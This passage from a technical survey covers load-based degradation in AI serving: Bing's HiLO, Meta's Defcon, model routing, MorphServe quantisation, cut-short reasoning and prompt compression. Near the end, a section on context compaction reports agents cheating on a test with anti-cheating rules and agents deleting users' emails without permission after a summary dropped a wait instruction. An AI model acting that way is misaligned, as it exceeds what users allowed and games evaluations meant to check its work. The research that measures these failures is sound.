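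Laboratory research suggests that people work around poor results, so degradation can do harm without a visible rise in query reformulation. Smith and Kantor (2008), in *User Adaptation*, asked 36 people to find good sources on 12 topics through what they believed was ordinary Google. For four of the topics, one group secretly got results from rank 300 onwards, presented as the top ones. This group found about as many good sources as the control group in about the same time, but sent more queries per minute and chose a larger share of bad sources. In another group, whose results varied in quality from query to query, the query rate didn't rise significantly. *Fading Away* (2013) compared a commercial search system with a deliberately degraded version. People avoided the poor results, but there was no change in how often they reworded their queries or how long they took.

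Bing's users were not asked in any of these experiments whether they had noticed anything. Some evidently had to search again, but a user who gets poor results can't tell whether the servers were busy or the query was hard.

### Meta's switches and user reports

Meta's system for Facebook, Instagram and Messenger makes more visible cuts. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes switches, called knobs, that turn off individual features or replace them with ones that need less computing. One knob makes Facebook list comments in chronological order instead of ranking them with a model. Some products have hundreds of knobs, in three groups that should cut a product's demand by 5%, 10% and 20%.

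People operate Defcon, whereas HiLO runs automatically. On 27 October 2022, demand for Facebook began to rise unexpectedly at about 5 a.m. Operators turned on the first group of Defcon's switches at about 6:35 and the second at about 7:15, then turned both off at about 8:00. Manual operation suits emergencies that occur a few times a year, but it would be too slow for Bing, which has about two surges a week, some of which end within ten minutes.

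Unlike Microsoft, Meta published results for its deepest level of degradation. With all of one product's switches on, people spent 11% less time in the app, and interactions such as comments and reactions fell by 5%. When Meta tested several products together, users also reported more problems than usual. Meza and colleagues conclude that such changes do "not go unnoticed", though they expect an overload without Defcon to produce far more reports.

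Meta's users thus noticed the degradation, but the HiLO results don't show whether Bing's did, because Microsoft published neither complaint counts nor user data for L3 to L5. Whether users notice probably depends on the type of cut as well as its depth. Users can easily recognise and report a missing feature, but a page of search results that leaves out the best site looks normal.

### Copilot Search hides its features

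Most of the evidence from Bing concerns the ranking of web pages. The nearest thing to a chatbot in HiLO is Copilot Search, a conversational search service within Bing that relies on large language models. It has five states:

| State | What changes for the user |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing |
| L1 | The Copilot Search tab moves further to the right |
| L2 | Additional suggestions disappear |
| L3 | Positional features disappear |
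| L4 | The tab disappears |

These steps reduce how many people start a conversation and how many extra calls go to the model. None of them shortens a prompt or switches to a weaker model, so someone who still finds the tab at L1 should get the same answer as at L0. At L4, nobody can open the tab. The approach resembles the refusals in Kimi's Mooncake system more than answering with less compute, except that users see no error message, and those who rarely use the tab may not realise it has gone.

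Risvik and colleagues show Copilot Search moving through these states in three regions during a real overload, but they don't report how much capacity this saved or how it affected users. Their relevance results don't measure how the same policy would affect generated text. Evaluating fewer pages may move one good link down a list that still contains others, whereas an error in a generated answer can make the whole answer wrong.

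### Two weeks of hidden shortage

The cuts worked well enough that operators underestimated a capacity shortage. At one point a model did not have enough capacity, and Bing went into degraded states every day, in several data centres, for more than two weeks. OneDCG and error rates stayed within their limits, and stability recovered quickly each time.

For users, this blurred the line between load-triggered and static degradation. The degraded mode still switched off when load fell, but it came back the next day, and people who searched at busy hours kept getting it. A 0.5-point limit on each drop doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict how often drops occur. The company also has little reason to add capacity quickly, since running with too few GPUs costs less than buying more.

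Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long Bing degrades. If one model causes unusually deep or long degradation, engineers treat it as a severity-2 incident, the same category as the original failure, even when the relevance score is within its limit.

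## Switching to smaller or lower-precision models under load: best-effort routing and MorphServe

Learned best-effort serving, a research system, sends some requests to smaller models during an overload. MorphServe, another research system, keeps the same model but runs some of its layers at lower precision until the overload ends. Microsoft's HiLO can hide the Copilot Search tab during an overload, but people who still find the tab get answers from the usual model.

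### Choosing a model size for each request

In *Learned Best-Effort LLM Serving*, Jha, Hooper and colleagues (2024) loaded three models from Meta's open OPT family, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, onto each of four GPUs. Every request came from one of four multiple-choice tests and had a deadline of 40 milliseconds per token. A small neural network, the router, assigned each request to one of the three models.

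The team trained the router by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The router bases each decision on three things, which together form the state: the test that the request comes from, the number of requests in progress at each model, and the current arrival rate. The action is the choice of model. The reward is

reward = w × A

where w is 1 if the answer meets its deadline and 0 if it doesn't, and A is the chosen model's accuracy on that test divided by the largest model's:

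| Model size | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | COPA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the medium model is certain to answer on time, the largest model gets a higher average reward on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, when its own chance of being on time is above 78%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the threshold is 96%. The trained router accordingly used the largest model much more for HellaSwag than for the other tests. Its training also counted later rewards, because a request sent to a busy model slows down the ones after it.

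In the first experiment, the load rose in stages from 0.25 to 48 requests per second. With only the largest model, performance fell sharply above two requests per second. The router kept the service available at more than ten times that load by sending most requests to the medium model and eventually to the smallest. With routing, the answers at low load were about as accurate as the largest model's.

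The team then made the arrival rate jump at random and averaged performance over every 20 consecutive requests. Peak performance here means the accuracy of the largest model with every deadline met.

| Share of peak performance | Stretches with the router | Stretches with the largest model only | Stretches with the medium model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 142 | 307 | 0 |
| At least 98% | 713 | 307 | 0 |
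| At least 96% | 1,264 | 307 | 0 |
| At least 94% | 1,723 | 625 | 154 |

The 10,000 requests contain nearly 10,000 overlapping stretches. The router stayed above 96% of peak performance in about 13% of them, 4.1 times as often as the largest model alone, which did so in about 3%. Under the rules that generated the workload, about 72% of requests should arrive at rates above two per second, so the router had to use smaller models most of the time. The largest model alone had more perfect stretches than the router because it loses no accuracy when load is low.

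The router exceeded 90% of peak performance 1.51 times as often as the largest model, even though the router ran on four GPUs and the largest model on eight.

The accuracy values make the small models look better than they are, though. COPA and PIQA offer two options per question, so random guessing would get half of them right and earn a value of at least 0.50. Guessing would not produce a usable essay or a working program. The router also needs to know each request's task type, but chat messages arrive without labels. Finally, the two smaller models take up a quarter of each GPU's memory even when idle, which leaves less for the largest model's KV cache.

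### Routers that ignore load

Many routers choose between models to save money. RouteLLM, an example from 2024, learns which model to prefer from pairwise data, as *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) notes. It sends a prompt to the expensive model if that model is likely enough to give the better answer. The operator sets the required likelihood to fit a budget, and the router doesn't take load into account. If it sends 30% of prompts to the large model, that model gets three requests per second when ten arrive and 12 when 40 arrive. The large model's queue can then keep growing while the small model has spare capacity.

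*HW-Router* (2026) measured what a router gains by taking the state of the hardware into account. It gives each model the score

(1 − λ) × quality − λ × cost

and the operator sets λ according to how much speed matters. Two other routers, CARROT and IRT-Router, used fixed estimates of cost. To reach a quality score of 0.62, they needed about 40 seconds per request and HW-Router needed 16.

The advantage of load-aware routing grows with traffic. *RouteBalance* (2026) compared a load-aware router with 246 settings of other routers. At equal quality, the load-aware router's average latency was lower by a median of 23% at 12 requests per second and 60% at 42. Load-aware routing can also address part of Bing's objection to routing, because it can send even seemingly easy queries to the large model whenever that model has spare capacity.

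Some routers account for congestion only on average. The policy in *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) factors in the long-run load that its own decisions put on each model, but not the current queues. It can prevent chronic overload of the best model, but it doesn't change how it routes requests during a sudden burst, so its effect on quality stays the same.

### Swapping layers in the middle of an answer

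A router has to choose a model before the answer begins, since a model of a different size can't use the first model's KV cache. MorphServe can change precision between tokens, because a quantised layer produces keys and values of the same size and format as the original layer.

The preparation takes place before the service starts. A model such as Llama 2 7B consists of 32 layers, and rounding does more harm in some than in others. Su and colleagues rank the layers with three measures, each a cosine similarity. This is a number that equals 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge:

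LTS = cos(layer's input, layer's output)

LRS = cos(output of the 16-bit layer, output of the quantised layer)

MDS = cos(model's output before this swap, model's output after it)

The first is high if the layer changes little of what passes through it. The second is high if quantisation hardly alters the layer's own output. The third shows the effect on the whole model, given the layers that are already quantised. A weighted sum combines them:

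LIS = α₁ × LTS + α₂ × LRS + β × MDS

MorphServe calls this the Layer Importance Score, a confusing name because the layers with the highest scores are the safest to quantise. The ranking program quantises the layer with the highest score, recalculates MDS for the rest and repeats. For 32 layers, this means 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 trials, which take under 15 minutes on one GPU.

The order in which MorphServe swaps layers matters less than how many it swaps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. With eight layers at 4 bits, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B rose from 5.47 to 5.49 in the calculated order and to 5.50 in a random order. With all 32 layers at 4 bits, it was 5.60. MorphServe can therefore skip the ranking for a new model and swap from the first layer to the last.

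At runtime, a monitor tracks memory use, queue length, throughput, TTFT and TPOT, smoothing each over short periods. When one of these figures crosses a threshold set by the operator, a controller has the GPU swap the next layers on the list. Su and colleagues give two example thresholds, a KV cache more than 85% full and a queueing delay above 100 milliseconds.

MorphServe keeps copies of every layer at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits in the computer's main memory. To swap layer 28, for example, it copies the 4-bit version over the 16-bit one at the same address in GPU memory while the GPU is still computing the earlier layers. For Llama 2 7B, the copy takes about 4 milliseconds and the whole swap about 6. Copying a 16-bit layer back after the burst takes about 16 milliseconds. HiLO, by comparison, makes a decision every two minutes.

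### What the freed memory is worth

A layer of Llama 2 7B takes about 0.4 GB at 16 bits and 0.1 GB at 4 bits, so each swap frees 0.3 GB. MorphServe immediately adds this space to the KV cache. For every token, the cache holds a key and a value in each of 32 layers. Each consists of 4,096 numbers of two bytes:

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB

Swapping one layer therefore frees space for about 570 tokens. In the tests with this model, each request had a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer, or 768 tokens in all. Swapping eight layers frees space for about 4,580 tokens, enough for about six more requests.

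The test GPU had 24 GB of memory. The model's weights take about 13.5 GB, which leaves room for at most 26 requests of this length, so six more is a considerable gain. The gain would be larger with Llama 3 8B, in which groups of attention heads share their keys and values, so each token takes a quarter of the cache space and the same 0.3 GB holds four times as many tokens. Long prompts reduce the gain. Swapping eight layers of Llama 2 7B would make room for only two more requests of 2,000 tokens.

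Lower precision during an overload can also affect tokens generated afterwards, although Su and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is confined to tokens generated during the overload. If a quantised layer leads the model to choose a different word, the rest of the answer builds on that word. The keys and values computed during the overload also stay in the cache, so later tokens generated at full precision still depend on slightly altered data. If a request's prompt goes through prefill during a burst, its altered keys and values stay in use until the answer ends.

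### Latency and quality in the tests

The MorphServe paper tested four models (Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and CodeLlama 34B) on replayed Azure and BurstGPT traffic. On average, MorphServe reduced violations of the latency targets by 92.45% compared with the full-precision model.

MorphServe has two modes. Accuracy mode waits for higher pressure before it swaps layers and limits how many it swaps. It improved P95 TTFT by 2.2 to 3.9 times and lowered quality scores by 0.11% to 2.18%, whereas keeping all layers at 4 bits throughout lowered them by 2.34% to 9.47%. Performance mode swaps more layers and starts sooner, and it improved P95 TTFT by 3.4 to 19.5 times. It was as fast as the constantly quantised model and gave better answers.

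MorphServe also handled 1.6 to 1.83 times as many requests before TTFT rose sharply. In accuracy mode, average TPOT was up to 6% longer than at full precision, but TPOT for the slowest 1% improved by a factor of up to 1.23 because fewer answers stalled for lack of cache space.

These figures first appeared in a May 2025 preprint. The final abstract for the MLSys 2026 conference, by Su, Yang and five others, keeps the main results and adds two comparisons. MorphServe lost 41.3% less accuracy than "planning-based" quantisation, which presumably fixes each layer's precision before deployment. Its P95 TTFT was also up to 2.4 times shorter than with KV cache compression.

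### How far the evidence goes

The experiments used a 72-second extract from each trace, with the request rate divided by 4.75 for Azure and 1.75 for BurstGPT to suit the test machines. Extracts this short can show how MorphServe reacts to a burst, but reveal little about an overload lasting hours. If arrivals stayed above 1.83 times the full-precision capacity, the queue would grow despite the swaps. MorphServe doesn't forecast traffic, so it reacts only once pressure has built up.

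All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are very small by today's standards. They may also lose less quality from rounding than newer models do. With all layers at 4 bits, perplexity rose by 2.4% in Llama 2 7B but by 6.4% in the newer Llama 3 8B. Each test ran on a single GPU, while large models need several. Yang considers a full multi-GPU evaluation important.

The prompts were also short, at 512 or 1,024 tokens. One of the four datasets, GovReport, contains government documents averaging more than 2,000 tokens, so the models must have summarised a typical document from only part of its text. Missing text lowers the score at any precision and may hide small differences between precisions.

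The quality scores are crude. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and Rouge-L measures the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. If a ten-word answer matches the reference except that it gives 400 instead of 40, it scores 0.9 on both. A correct answer in different words may score much lower. Yang advises services with strict requirements for factuality or safety to set cautious thresholds and test their own outputs. Nobody asked people to rate MorphServe's answers, although other researchers have done this for permanently quantised models.

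An average over the whole test also hides which users get worse answers. If the average quality loss is 2% and all of it occurs in the 20% of answers written during the burst, those answers lose 10%, about as much as under the worst constant quantisation. Users who always work at the busiest hour would gain little from full precision at night.

### Changing the precision of whole steps

MorphServe quantises only the weights and still does its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, so it saves memory but little computation. Other systems also quantise the activations, the intermediate results passed between layers, so that the GPU can use faster low-precision arithmetic.

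*NestedFP* (2025) switches between 16-bit and 8-bit execution. In a one-minute test with Llama 3.1 8B, the load varied between 1 and 11 requests per second, and the target was a time per output token (TPOT) below 33 milliseconds. The 16-bit model missed this target for 19 seconds and the 8-bit model for 8 seconds. The switching system met the target as often as the 8-bit model did and ran at 16 bits over 68% of the time.

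In *NestMSQ* (2026), the weights can stay at 4 bits while activation precision changes from one step to the next. One setting uses 4-bit activations for prefill and 16-bit activations for decode, which recovers some of the accuracy lost to 4-bit arithmetic. At low load, almost all output tokens get 16-bit activations. That share falls when answers are short or more than 32 requests decode at once, because decode steps that also process another request's prompt run in the prefill mode. This doesn't reduce speed, but it means less of the lost accuracy is recovered.

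With these methods, a user's answer depends partly on how many requests other people are sending at that moment. A new prompt from someone else may cause the server to generate the next few words of an answer already in progress at 4-bit precision.

Lower precision isn't always faster. *The Price of Precision* (2026) tested models with 4-bit weights at one to 64 simultaneous requests. At low load, using the activation format a cost model predicted would be fastest was up to 25% faster than always using 4-bit activations. At 64 requests, the two approaches were within about 1%. A fixed rule that kept 16-bit activations for longer was up to 23% slower at that load. A provider that quantises everything may therefore lose both speed and accuracy when load is low.

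### Cutting reasoning short

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. The chain takes far more tokens than the answer, so a provider can save a lot of computing by ending it early.

*Late but Valuable* (2026) shows why a server under load might switch to a smaller or lower-precision model. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, increasing simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 cut the speed of each answer from 39 to 18 tokens per second. Within a 45-second deadline, the model could generate about 1,500 tokens per answer at low load but only 600 at high load. At high load, the median reasoning answer was about 1,260 tokens long, and only 1.4% of reasoning answers met the deadline.

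Models don't reliably follow a request to be brief. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 reasoning tokens when asked for 256, and went over the budget on 82.5% of problems. When asked for 1,024, it used 735. A service that needs to guarantee shorter reasoning has to cut it off.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, do this in two ways. At natural breaks in the reasoning, often marked by words such as "Wait", the system has the model produce a trial answer and calculates its confidence from the token probabilities. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the reasoning ends. The threshold depends on L, the smoothed number of active requests:

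threshold = 0.95 − 0.04 × tanh((L − 10) / 10)

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, which prevents extreme changes in the threshold. The threshold is 0.95 at 10 active requests, 0.92 at 20 and 0.91 at 40. LASER caps it at 0.97.

The system also limits the number of reasoning steps in advance. A request with a 150-token prompt can take at most ten steps when there are up to ten active requests, five when there are 20 and two when there are 40. Longer prompts get more steps because they are assumed to contain harder problems. This assumption is weak, since a very hard maths problem may fit on one line. The step limit probably accounts for most of the reduction in load during an overload, because only 2% to 6% of confidence values are in the middle range where a slightly lower threshold would make a difference.

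Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.95, LASER reduced average latency by 17% to 38% and lowered accuracy by an average of one percentage point. Accuracy fell more, by 1.4 to 5.0 points, for one of the two models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. At eight requests per second, the share of answers from the other model, Qwen3-4B, that arrived within 30 seconds rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, so most users would still have waited longer than that.

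The simulated server handled one request at a time and completed only about one every three seconds, so even the lightest load, one request every two seconds, overloaded it. Tang and colleagues recorded the accuracy and duration of each answer before simulating the queue, so the accuracy figures may not show what happens when a real queue cuts reasoning to two steps.

*Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) sets a separate reasoning-token budget for each type of task, weighing the gain in accuracy against the average time that requests spend in the system. It does not adjust these budgets from minute to minute as queues change.

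### ChatGPT's announced fallbacks

OpenAI openly switches ChatGPT users to a smaller model, mainly based on how much each person has used the service. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, free users could send ten messages in five hours and Plus subscribers could send 80 in three hours before their chats switched to GPT-5 mini, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*, which took the limits from an OpenAI support document.

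For the later GPT-5.5, the limit on the Plus and Go plans was 160 messages every three hours. After that, according to OpenAI's help page, chats would use the mini version until the limit reset. The switch depended on a subscriber's message count rather than server load, so a subscriber could get the smaller model while half the GPUs were idle, or keep the full one at the busiest hour. Such a limit reduces total demand, and heavy users can learn about it in advance.

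Free users' limits were less predictable because, according to the same page, they could vary with "system conditions" and other factors. If these conditions include load, a free user's access to GPT-5.5 could shrink on a busy day. OpenAI has since begun to roll out GPT-6 to paying users, according to its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Free users get unlimited everyday text messages, with separate limits for tools such as image creation, according to the *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

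On 9 September, OpenAI (2026) ended one of these fallbacks for spoken conversations. Plus and Pro subscribers who reach their voice limit no longer continue with a smaller model, GPT-Live mini. Plus subscribers get up to three hours a day with the full model, GPT-Live-1. Go subscribers, who previously had access to the full model, now use GPT-Live-1 mini from the start regardless of load, for up to three hours.

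On 1 June 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was less available to free users. *Decreased ChatGPT availability for Free users* (2026) attributed the incident to limited capacity. Half an hour later it reported that success rates were back to normal, so at least some free users had received no answer.

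## Shortening the prompt: LLMLingua and its successors

A provider can also reduce load by shortening the prompt and leaving the model unchanged. A program chooses which parts of the prompt to remove. If it removes an important fact, the full model, running at full precision, still gives a fluent answer based on an incomplete prompt.

### Messages, documents or single words

Dropping old messages from a conversation takes almost no computation. OpenAI's interface for spoken conversations drops the oldest ones first, according to *Class RealtimeTruncation*, a reference page for one of the company's programming libraries. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, has an option that cuts from the middle, according to its *Message Transforms*. This preserves the opening message, where people often state the task and its rules.

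Many services search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Under load, such a service could add fewer. If it normally adds ten passages of 500 tokens each, adding only the best four saves 3,000 tokens, but the model won't see the answer if it is in one of the six dropped passages.

Deleting single words is more selective, but a program has to score every word first. Agents often use compaction, in which a model writes a summary to replace the older part of the session. This requires an extra model call.

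### How LLMLingua chooses words

*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method from Microsoft based on the idea that a predictable word carries little information. A small language model calculates how surprising each token in the prompt is, given the text before it, and the method removes tokens that don't exceed a threshold.

The operator sets the compression rate τ, the share of tokens that should remain. A rate of 0.2 is also known as 5x compression. Instructions and questions matter more than worked examples, which often repeat one another, so LLMLingua aims to keep 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question. The examples get what is left of the budget. With L for the length in tokens, their rate is

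τ(examples) = (τ × L − 0.85 × L(instruction) − 0.9 × L(question)) / L(examples)

A 2,000-token prompt might contain 100 tokens of instruction, a 100-token question and 1,800 tokens of examples. At 5x compression, 400 tokens should remain. The instruction and question use 175 of them, which leaves 225 for the examples, or 12.5% of their original length. LLMLingua first drops whole examples, keeping the most surprising ones up to twice this budget. It then deletes individual tokens from the remaining text, working in 100-token segments.

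*LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the surprise score with a trained classifier. The researchers had GPT-4 shorten meeting transcripts only by deleting words, then trained the classifier on the original and shortened texts to estimate the probability that a word should stay. To compress a prompt, LLMLingua-2 keeps the fraction τ of words with the highest probabilities, in their original order. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas LLMLingua uses only the text before it.

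An invented example shows what pruned text can look like. A shop's rules contain this sentence of 20 words:

> You can return the shoes within 30 days of the delivery date, but not if you have worn them outside.

At 2x compression, it might become:

> return shoes within 30 days delivery not if worn outside

The grammar is gone, but a language model can still answer questions about it. At 4x, five words remain:

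> return shoes 30 days worn

A model that reads this may tell a customer that the shop takes back worn shoes.

### The break-even point

Compression shortens the wait for the first token only if

compressor time + prefill of the shortened prompt < prefill of the full prompt

*Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat et al., 2026) measured compression time in a study of more than 30,000 runs. On an A100, LLMLingua-2 took about three seconds to compress 48,000 tokens, and the time grew in proportion to length, at about 0.06 seconds per 1,000 tokens. LLMLingua was about seven times slower.

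Prefill time depends on the model. Suppose that an A100 runs Llama 3 8B at 150 trillion operations per second, about half the chip's maximum. A rough estimate for a prompt of x thousand tokens is then

prefill time = 0.107x + 0.00175x² seconds

The first term is the work of passing each token through the weights, and the second is the work of relating the tokens to one another. At 2x compression, the estimate gives these results:

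| Prompt | Full prefill | Compressor | Shortened prefill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.108 s | 0.063 s | 0.054 s | 0.008 s slower |
| 16,000 tokens | 2.15 s | 1.00 s | 0.97 s | 0.19 s faster |

The break-even point is at about 7,000 tokens. The estimate is too optimistic at 5x compression, where it predicts a gain at any length. When Kummer and colleagues ran Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, on the widely used serving program vLLM, compression made prompts of up to 4,000 tokens slower, even at 5x.

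Earlier studies reported much larger speed-ups. At 5x compression, Jiang and colleagues cut the total time for a maths problem from 8.6 to 2.3 seconds, and Pan and colleagues cut the time for a meeting transcript from 14.9 to 5.2 seconds. Both teams used the V100, an older GPU. The serving software probably matters as well, because Kummer and colleagues got speed-ups of three to four times with Hugging Face Transformers, a library not optimised for serving, and hardly any with vLLM. For a model with 70 billion parameters on vLLM, the largest speed-up was 1.4 times, with 16,000-token prompts. Two OpenAI models showed no reliable gain, and some long prompts took more than twice as long with compression.

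A fast compressor can still save time when the model takes a long time to answer. In *PoC* (2026), compression adds about 29 milliseconds per 512 tokens, while a run without compression takes 5.3 seconds. The compression rate is nearly the same as in the A100 measurements.

The computation saved also depends on the compressor's size relative to the main model. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, with a 7-billion-parameter compressor and a 175-billion-parameter main model, 5x compression reduces total computation to about 26% of what it would be without compression. By the same formula, using this compressor with an 8-billion-parameter model would raise total computation to 160%.

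### When the compressor shares a busy GPU

Kummer and colleagues processed one request at a time, so their results don't account for queueing. When requests queue, the time spent compressing one prompt can also delay the requests behind it.

Suppose nine prompts of 1,000 tokens arrive per second, at random moments, at a GPU that does only prefill. With full prompts, the queueing formula from *BrownoutServe* gives an average of 2.3 seconds from arrival to first token. Running the compressor on the same GPU raises the processing time per prompt from 0.108 to 0.116 seconds. A single user on an idle GPU would wait only eight milliseconds longer, but at nine prompts per second, 1.05 seconds of work arrives every second and the queue grows without limit.

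Long prompts give the opposite result. If 16,000-token prompts arrive at 0.45 per second, the average time falls from 36 seconds to about 9.5 seconds when the same GPU compresses them first. Near saturation, even a 9% cut in work greatly shortens the queue.

Moving the compressor to a second GPU would reduce the average to about 2.7 seconds. The provider could instead use the second GPU for ordinary prefill and split the requests between the two, which would bring the average to about 3.2 seconds without deleting half of every prompt.

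These figures assume that the compressor keeps the GPU busy throughout. In the A100 measurements, however, the small model accounted for only about 5% of the compression time, and the rest went on step-by-step processing around it. A well-designed server could use the gaps for other work. The compressor also takes up at least 2 GB of GPU memory, enough for about 15,000 tokens of Llama 3 8B's cache. But the calculation leaves out the cache space that a pruned prompt saves, so a service that runs out of memory before computing power would gain more than these figures suggest.

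### Pruning against prefix caching

Prefix caching, which Mooncake uses to save prefill work, works only up to the first point where a new prompt differs from an earlier one. If compression deletes a word near the start, the cached results for all the text after it can't be reused.

If a user adds a 500-token message to a cached conversation of 20,000 tokens, the server has to process only the 500 new tokens. If a program first removes 2,000 tokens near the beginning, the server has to process about 18,000, or 36 times as many. The shorter conversation takes up less memory from then on, but during an overload the extra prefill adds work to a server that is already behind.

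Ou and Lentz (2026), in *Callo*, measured cache misses in sessions of coding agents that replace old tool outputs with placeholders. These edits caused 53% to 87% of requests to miss the cache, depending on the model and on whether the agent kept five or ten recent outputs. The median miss required prefill of 3,100 to 10,900 tokens, while the average reply had only 117 to 224. Ou and Lentz also cite research in which removing redundant content cut input by 40% to 60% without reducing the number of solved tasks. Agent designers still often avoid such edits because of the repeated prefill.

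Pruning doesn't always increase prefill, though. In *ModHarness-RL* (2026), 58% to 72% of prompt tokens came from the cache with compression, compared with 64% to 95% without, but the compressed prompts were so much shorter that total prefill still fell in three of four comparisons, by up to 35%. The compression program follows fixed rules, so it usually compresses an old message the same way each time, and the message's cache remains valid.

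A compressor that responds to load would lose this advantage. If it kept 80% of a conversation at one moment and 50% five minutes later, the compressed text of the early messages would change, and the server would have to process them again. Restoring the full text after the peak would require another prefill, which could push a service near its limit back into overload.

Providers design their systems to keep the cache usable. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns developers that clearing old tool results invalidates the cache, and describes a setting for the minimum number of tokens to clear each time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, puts the text that changes least at the start of every request.

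### Questions, summaries and code

How much pruning lowers quality depends heavily on the task. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on LongBench, a collection of tasks with prompts averaging about 10,300 tokens. They compared LLMLingua-2 with SBERT, a retrieval method that keeps the text most similar to the question. Higher scores are better, and the scoring method varies by task.

| Task | Full prompt | LLMLingua-2, 3x | LLMLingua-2, 5x | SBERT, 3x |
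|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 39.7 | 35.5 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Questions about several documents | 38.7 | 38.7 | 33.1 | 37.4 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| Tasks with worked examples | 67.0 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| Code | 54.2 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 34.5 |
| Synthetic tasks | 37.8 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 51.0 |

For questions about one document, quality falls gradually, by 11% at 3x compression and 25% at 5x. These averages combine answers that stay correct with answers that fail because compression removed the relevant words. Summaries hardly suffer, probably because long texts state their main points more than once. Kummer and colleagues tested newer models at an average of about 3.7x and also found that summary quality was stable, even at 5.7x. Question answering got worse in models that could read the full prompt. Mistral 7B held steady or improved slightly, but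 only because its 8,000-token limit would have cut off part of the uncompressed text.

The rise in the code scores is misleading. Kummer and colleagues note that in one of the code tests, the compressor shortens only the surrounding snippets and leaves the code to be completed intact. Models do just as well without the snippets. In another test, the completions became clearly less similar to the correct code even though compression reached only 1.4x.

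One synthetic task is to count the different passages in a text, and another is to give the number of the passage that matches a description. Compression can delete the paragraph numbers, and without them the model can't answer correctly however well it understands the text. Accuracy in counting passages fell from just under 20% to below 4.5%. In the earlier test, SBERT scored higher than the full prompt on these tasks, which suggests that selecting larger pieces of text does less damage to the numbering.

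Tests that use worked examples can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues shortened a prompt of maths examples by a factor of 20, and accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 78.85% to 77.33%. But the compressor left most of the question intact, so the result doesn't show that a provider could safely remove 95% of a contract or a bug report.

### Rules that vanish from long sessions

In long agent sessions, compaction often preserves the agent's work better than the rules it was given for doing that work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, each scored about the same at every threshold. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and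 about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

What the program discards matters too. Removing old reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench from 0.59 to 0.43 but did no such harm to the other two models. (Clearing old reasoning was also one of three changes that lowered the quality of Claude Code in spring 2026.)

The agents could recover lost facts by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. On a test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. These omissions did not explain why agents cheated, because they began cheating before the first compaction. In real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6% of users' requirements for the product, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of their instructions on what to leave alone.

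Losing one such instruction can lead an agent to act without permission. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13.

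The same team planted instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens. Compaction methods preserved only 17% of them on average. LLMLingua-2 preserved none, and keeping only the five latest turns also preserved none. An instruction not to delete anything takes up a dozen tokens among 100,000, so losing it would barely change a score for the whole text. A separate program that extracts such instructions and adds them back after compaction preserved over 90%.

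### Compressing while the queue is long

*Aggron* (Ravi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a research prototype, comes closest to load-triggered pruning. Ravi, Ye and colleagues observed that agent requests on a busy server spend more than 60% of their time in the queue. The server can use this time to summarise the requests, and the summaries need little of the memory that the waiting requests lack.

Aggron summarises only what it classes as prose, such as web pages and the model's own reasoning. It leaves file contents, database results and test logs unchanged because summaries of code tend to lose variable names. In a bug-fixing test, agents whose whole context could be summarised at 4,000 tokens solved 58% of tasks, compared with 64% at 120,000. For web research, the scores were 41.2% and 42.2%. The drop for code is plausible but uncertain, since the success rate on that test can vary by more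 than six points between identical runs.

The queue determines how early Aggron summarises. It does so when the prose since the last file, database result or log exceeds

θ = 4,032 − g × (4,032 − 1,024) tokens

where g lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for old, large requests far back in the queue. A request about to run has a threshold of 4,032 tokens, and one with g = 0.5 has a threshold of 2,528. Aggron also checks that the summary should be ready before the request's turn comes and that it will free some memory.

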